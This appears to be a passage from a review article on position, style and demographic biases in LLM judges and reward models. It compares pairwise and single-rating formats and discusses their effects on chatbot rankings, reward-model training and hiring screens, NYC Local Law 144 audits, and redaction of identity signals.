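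Yin and colleagues suggest raising the temperature to find preferences that position hides. In their example, a judge values option A at 5 and option B at 5.1, and whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. At a temperature of zero, the first option always wins, so A and B win equally often over the two orders. If random noise shifts the judgment by up to 0.4 in either direction, B wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second, or 62.5% overall. The researchers call such a preference fragile. They also had models choose a paint colour for a child's room, testing 12 combinations of model and colour quality. At temperature zero, position decided at least 98% of the choices in every combination, but at temperature one, eight combinations showed a significant preference. The size of the win rate is still hard to interpret because it depends on how much noise the higher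 temperature adds.

In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) show the same problem in questions about values. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 20 times in each option order, so averaging the two orders made it look perfectly neutral. Across 18 dilemmas, the model mostly gave the same letter in both orders on 61% when accessed through a subscription command-line tool, 39% when the researchers used the developer interface directly, and 22% when they also enabled reasoning. An indifferent model would do this by chance on about 34% of dilemmas. Because an even split alone does not show that a model is neutral, Won and colleagues recommend reporting the share of items on which the answer follows the letter.

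Single ratings also have a position bias. The prompt often lists the possible scores with a description of each, and judges can favour a score because of its place in the list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated the list so that each of five scores appeared equally often in each place. When Gemma-3-27B judged summaries, it chose the last score in the list 31% of the time and the first 12% of the time. An unbiased judge would choose each 20% of the time. Depending on the judge, changing only the order of the scores changed which answer came out best on 15% to 41% of prompts.

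This bias is less of a problem for measuring disparities, as long as the list stays the same, because it affects both copies of a matched résumé. It cannot by itself favour one group, but it could still push both copies towards the same score and hide a small difference.

### From tone to identity

The style experiments show that comparing answers side by side can give more weight to a feature that should not matter, but they do not show that a judge will treat race or gender the same way. Tripathi and colleagues' judges rarely declared a tie between equally good answers that differed in tone, while the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study declared a tie for every set of applications that differed only in a name signalling race. A judge may have learned to ignore race but not assertiveness, like people who think identity should not count.

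The contrast may have other causes. The models were different, and an assertive rewrite changes the wording of a whole answer, whereas a new name changes only two words. Vohra and Ravikiran's models also judged applications to be tied when they differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the amount of text that differs may matter more than whether it concerns race.

The findings on style apply more directly when groups write differently. The language experiment gave the judges no names. A dialect can likewise reveal a writer's background without a name, and it also changes the wording. Kondapally and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-V3 fit this pattern, since its preference for Standard American English grew when it compared both versions of a tweet.

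A preference for assertive writing could therefore produce a gender gap even if the judge ignores gender, and removing names would not change that gap. Suppose 60% of men's cover letters and 40% of women's are assertive, and the letters are otherwise equally good. In a random pair of one man and one woman, only the man's letter is assertive 36% of the time, and only the woman's is assertive 16% of the time. If the assertive letter wins 55% of these pairs and men and women split the other pairs evenly, men win 51% overall. If comparing side by side raises that 55% to 70%, men win 54%.

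## Choosing a format when a language model is the judge

The harm from a 54% win rate depends on how the user applies the verdicts. A developer may average them to rank chatbots or train a new model on them, and an employer may use them to reject applicants.

### Ranking models and answers

Developers who rank chatbots average a judge's verdicts over many prompts. Averaging removes most of the noise, so in either format a small disparity can determine which of two otherwise equal chatbots ranks higher. Suppose one chatbot loses 52% of comparisons because it more often writes in a dialect that the judge is slightly biased against. In Thurstone's model, that corresponds to a gap of 0.07 standard deviations in single ratings. The disparity would become statistically significant after about 2,400 comparisons or 1,500 ratings of each chatbot.

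Two chatbots with average scores of 4.10 and 4.05 look tied to a reader, but a leaderboard sorted by wins puts one above the other. Publishing the win rate and its margin of error beside the rank would prevent most of the misunderstanding.

A small bias does more harm when an application has a judge pick one of several draft answers for each user. If the drafts are equally good and the judge is consistent, the bias determines which draft every user sees. If the judge instead rated each draft with a whole number, many would tie, and the application could choose among them at random.

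The more accurate format depends on the judge. On RewardBench, Wang and colleagues' best accuracy with GPT-4o was 90.5% when it compared answers and 88.0% when it scored them separately. Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate when it scored answers separately (79.3%) than when it compared them (74.2%). They think comparing requires a more powerful judge. A developer with a small judge therefore has a reason to use single ratings, apart from fairness. With a strong judge, it is usually better to compare ordinary answers in both orders. When some answers look better than they are, it may help to have the judge assess each one separately first, as in PREPAIR.

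### Labelling preferences for training

Developers often use preference labels to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single number, and then train a chatbot to write answers that get high numbers. For each labelled pair, the reward model's training minimises

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where r is the reward model's score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with scores in place of strengths. The loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's.

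Suppose a judge labels many pairs of equally good answers, one in Standard American English and one in African-American Vernacular English, and picks the standard version 55% of the time. The score gap that best fits these labels is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. A chatbot trained on these scores can gain 0.2 on every prompt by writing standard English. Developers usually subtract a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. In theory, the best trade-off then multiplies the odds of the standard version by e^(0.2/β). A chatbot that started by using each dialect half the time would use standard English 55% of the time if β is 1, 88% if β is 0.1, 98% if β is 0.05, and 100% if there is no penalty.

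Pairwise labels also show how consistent a preference is, but not how strong it is. If a judge has no noise and rates the standard version 0.05 points higher, it picks that version in every pair of equal quality. A reward model trained on these labels can always lower its loss by widening the gap between the two versions' scores, so no finite gap fits best. It could learn how small the preference is from pairs in which the standard version is slightly worse, but only if the dataset has enough of them. A reward model trained to predict precise single ratings would learn a gap of 0.05 points, although the chatbot's training could still exploit that gap.

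A majority preference does not always grow in this way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which analyses models' tendency to agree with users, finds that optimisation can amplify a bias in the learned reward but does not create it. Even if annotators favour agreeable answers in most pairs, the average reward may not, because a few lopsided preferences the other way can outweigh many slight ones.

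In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models pick up preferences about identity. They trained several on public datasets of pairwise preferences, then showed each one two copies of an answer with different opening sentences. A Llama 2 reward model trained on a legal advice forum preferred the copy beginning "I am a woman" to the one beginning "I am a man" 90% of the time, and "I am black" to "I am white" 79% of the time. The original models' preferences varied, but after training on the forum data they all favoured the same groups, so these preferences probably came from the data. Models trained on a different dataset, made up of machine-written answers, tended to favour "I am white" over "I am black".

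A reward model has almost no random noise, so even a weak preference could produce the 90%. The effect on accuracy is better evidence of the preference's strength. When the worse of two answers began "I am a woman" and the better one had no such opening, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points from about 79%, so the sentence must have outweighed real differences in quality in many pairs. However, few answers begin this way in practice, and the researchers did not train a chatbot on these rewards.

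In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a reward model from the Skywork family. It gave identical answers a higher score under a prompt about a white person than under one about a black person in 69% of cases, and a higher score under a male prompt than under a female one in 74%. A constant bonus for one group's prompts would not affect the chatbot's training, which compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. But if the reward model gives higher scores to different kinds of answer for different groups, the chatbot learns to treat those groups differently.

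After 1,000 steps of training on pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender, a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family gave better answers overall. But its yes/no decisions about people depended more on their demographic group, and it was worse at recognising when groups should receive equal treatment. Three LLM judges also found more differences in tone and advice between its answers to the two versions of a prompt.

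The researchers' most successful remedy was to score both groups' answers under the same prompt. They changed the pronouns and other demographic words in the answers about men to refer to women, scored these alongside the answers about women, and penalised any difference between the average scores. They then did the reverse. This kept the two sets of answers much closer, but none of their methods kept the model fully as even-handed as it was at the start.

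This is the most direct evidence that training on a learned reward can widen a demographic gap. Demir and colleagues did not test a reward model trained on single ratings, so their result does not show how much of the problem comes from the pairwise format. Similarly, *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that image reward models score pictures differently by race and gender, and that optimising image generators for those scores measurably shifts who appears in the output.

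Developers who use an LLM judge to label pairs can reduce the risk by keeping ties and recording the judge's probability for each answer, not just the winner. They can also add matched examples. Kumar and colleagues put randomly chosen identity sentences before the answers in their training data and left the labels unchanged. The preference between "woman" and "man" nearly disappeared, with little loss of accuracy. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that a higher benchmark score does not guarantee less social bias, so passing a standard test is not enough.

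### Screening people

An employer has a limited number of places, so a gap in scores matters because it affects who gets one. Suppose two equally large groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and group A's average is 0.2 standard deviations higher (d = 0.2). The table shows who advances under four rules.

| Who advances | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of each pair, one applicant from each group | 56% | 44% | 0.80 |
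| Winner of each pair, applicants paired at random | 53% | 47% | 0.89 |
| Everyone above the overall median | 54% | 46% | 0.85 |
| The top 10% of scores | 11.7% | 8.3% | 0.70 |

Comparing applicants from different groups side by side produces a lower ratio than a cutoff at the median, even though the judge's preference is the same. If the employer pairs applicants at random, half the comparisons are within a group and the ratio rises. The strictest cutoff produces the most unequal result, even though the judge rated each applicant separately. An employer who switches from comparisons to single ratings and then interviews only the top tenth could therefore make the outcome less equal.

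These figures include only a scale effect. If seeing applicants together raised d from 0.2 to 0.3, the first ratio would fall to 0.71. The first row also pairs applicants whose merit varies widely. The same lean would decide many more of the choices between finalists who are almost equally good.

US federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The unrounded ratio in the first row is 0.798, just below this threshold, while the ratio for the median cutoff is above it. The ratio falls to four-fifths at a d of about 0.20 with head-to-head choices between the groups, and at about 0.28 with a median cutoff.

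The rule's future is uncertain. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines containing it rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines. The National Law Review reports that the official agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

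New York City has its own requirement. Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated tool that substantially assists hiring or promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. The calculation, set out in the Rules of the City of New York under *Bias Audit*, depends on what the tool produces:

- If the tool selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. In the city's example, 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women advance, or 48% and 47%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.979.
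- If the tool gives scores, the auditor first finds the median for all applicants. Each group's scoring rate is the share of its members above that median, and the auditor divides it by the highest group's rate. In the city's example of a "culture fit" score, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women are above the median, so the women's ratio is 0.82.

Auditors make these calculations for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), confirms that the law requires no particular action if the results look bad, though other discrimination laws still apply. The department has not set a standard for statistical significance.

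The median rule works poorly for judges that give whole-number scores. Suppose 20% of group A score 5, 70% score 4 and 10% score 3, while the shares in group B are 15%, 70% and 15%. The median is 4, so only the 5s count as above it. The ratio is 15/20, or 0.75, although d is slightly below 0.2. Now suppose 20% of both groups score 5, but 5% of group A and 20% of group B score 3. The ratio is 1.00, but if the employer rejects everyone who scores 3, the selection rates are 95% and 80%, a ratio of 0.84.

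An impact ratio also differs from a demographic disparity for matched items because it compares real applicants, whose qualifications may differ between groups. A low ratio therefore does not prove that the judge responded to identity, and a judge biased against a group with better-qualified applicants can still produce a ratio of 1.00.

### The case for each format

Single ratings are easier to justify to the person judged, because an applicant's score does not depend on who else applied and the employer can tie it to a written standard. They also require fewer judgments. Rating 200 applicants takes 200 judgments, while comparing every pair takes 19,900. In the experiments on style, an assertive tone swayed judges less when they scored answers one at a time.

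Individual ratings can hide a real preference behind tied scores. This is harmless if the employer interviews everyone who scored 4. But if 50 applicants scored 4 and there are ten places, the preference may return when the employer asks the judge to choose among them. An auditor can detect the preference before it affects anyone by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one.

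Side-by-side comparison makes better use of small differences in merit, as it did for the employers in Bohnet and colleagues' experiment. A judge that sees both résumés may detect that only one applicant has managed a budget, even if it would give each a 4 when rating them separately.

When applicants are equally good and the judge cannot declare a tie, a slight preference unrelated to merit can decide every comparison. An employer can limit this by comparing only applicants who differ on a stated criterion, letting the judge declare ties, and breaking those ties at random.

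A user can also train a judge on pairs and then use it to judge single answers, as Zangooei and colleagues did. They compared their small judge with three larger models that had no special training, using six criteria such as hallucination and safety. Their judge beat the best of the three, Gemini 3.6 Flash, by an average of 11.8 points in F1 score.

### Auditing a judge

An auditor who wants to know whether a judge treats groups differently can proceed as follows:

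1. Test the format in use, with the same prompt, tie rule and settings. A judge that passes in one format may fail in another. One of Demir and colleagues' training methods did well on yes/no and multiple-choice tests but left clear differences in written answers. Smaller changes may matter less. When Vohra and Ravikiran had models return decisions through a software function instead of text, they detected no change in the results.
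2. Run the other format as a check. Single ratings show how large a gap is, and comparisons can expose one that rounding hides. If the observed wins exceed those that the ratings predict, comparing may have changed the judgments.
3. Swap identities on matched items, so that differences in merit cannot explain the result. Include some disguised prompts too, which rotate the identities among different items. In every subset of the data, check that each group received the same items.
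4. Present every comparison in both orders, so that position favours neither group, and report how often the verdict follows the position.
5. Allow ties and record them, even if the deployed version forbids them. The share of ties shows how often the judge has no clear preference. Report each group's wins as a share of all comparisons, as well as its share after dropping ties. If the deployed judge must choose, test forced choices too.
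6. Plant a known disparity. If the audit cannot find a gap that the auditor put there, its failure to find others means little. Besides altering the recorded results, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, an auditor could give one group's résumés five years of experience instead of six, which tests whether the prompts and the judge register a small difference at all.
7. Report gaps on a common scale with their margins of error. A rating gap of 0.1 points and a win rate of 54% are hard to compare until the auditor converts both into standard deviations. Then work out who would advance under the employer's actual rule, because the same d can produce very different ratios.

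The auditor should decide in advance how large a gap would matter and collect enough data to detect it. Repeating tests with the same few résumés or names does not replace testing a larger set. Vohra and Ravikiran also checked whether leaving out any one name changed their result.

A matched-item audit does not replace the audit required in New York. Under DCWP's guide, auditors must use records of the tool's real decisions and may use test data only when there are too few records for a statistically significant audit.

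### Removing identity signals

As a precaution, employers can delete names, pronouns and photographs from applications before giving them to the model. If a name was the only sign of an applicant's demographic group, the model's judgment can no longer depend on that group, whether it rates applications one at a time or compares them side by side. Deleting these details takes little effort, and for most jobs it removes no relevant information.

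Redacting demographic cues often removes only some of them. In Keita and colleagues' salary experiment, much of the gender gap came from descriptive words. A dialect, a women's college or membership of a cultural association can also reveal a person's group. An employer can shorten "captain of the women's chess team" to "captain of the chess team", but rewriting an applicant's prose in a standard style may change what it shows about their ability.

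One check is to ask a separate model to predict each applicant's group from the edited documents. If its predictions are better than chance, the documents still contain information about group membership. Chance-level accuracy is only weak evidence that this information is gone, because the judge may respond to a pattern that the other model missed.

An employer that removes applicants' race and sex from the judge's prompt still needs to keep them in its own records, because calculating an impact ratio requires them. DCWP's guide forbids auditors to infer an applicant's race or sex, for example from a name, so the employer has to collect this information from applicants and store it where the judge cannot access it.

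Removing identity from training data also has limits. Demir and colleagues first trained their model on 10,000 conversations that contained no references to people. The model was even-handed at first but became less so after they trained it against the reward model on prompts that mentioned race and gender.

The right answer sometimes depends on a person's identity. Medical advice, for example, may depend on a patient's sex, and a judge that is not told the patient's sex may reward an answer that is wrong for that patient. Demir and colleagues therefore worked with experts to sort prompts into three categories: those that should receive the same answer for both groups, those that should receive different answers, and those where either is acceptable. They acknowledge that these labels involve contestable value judgments.
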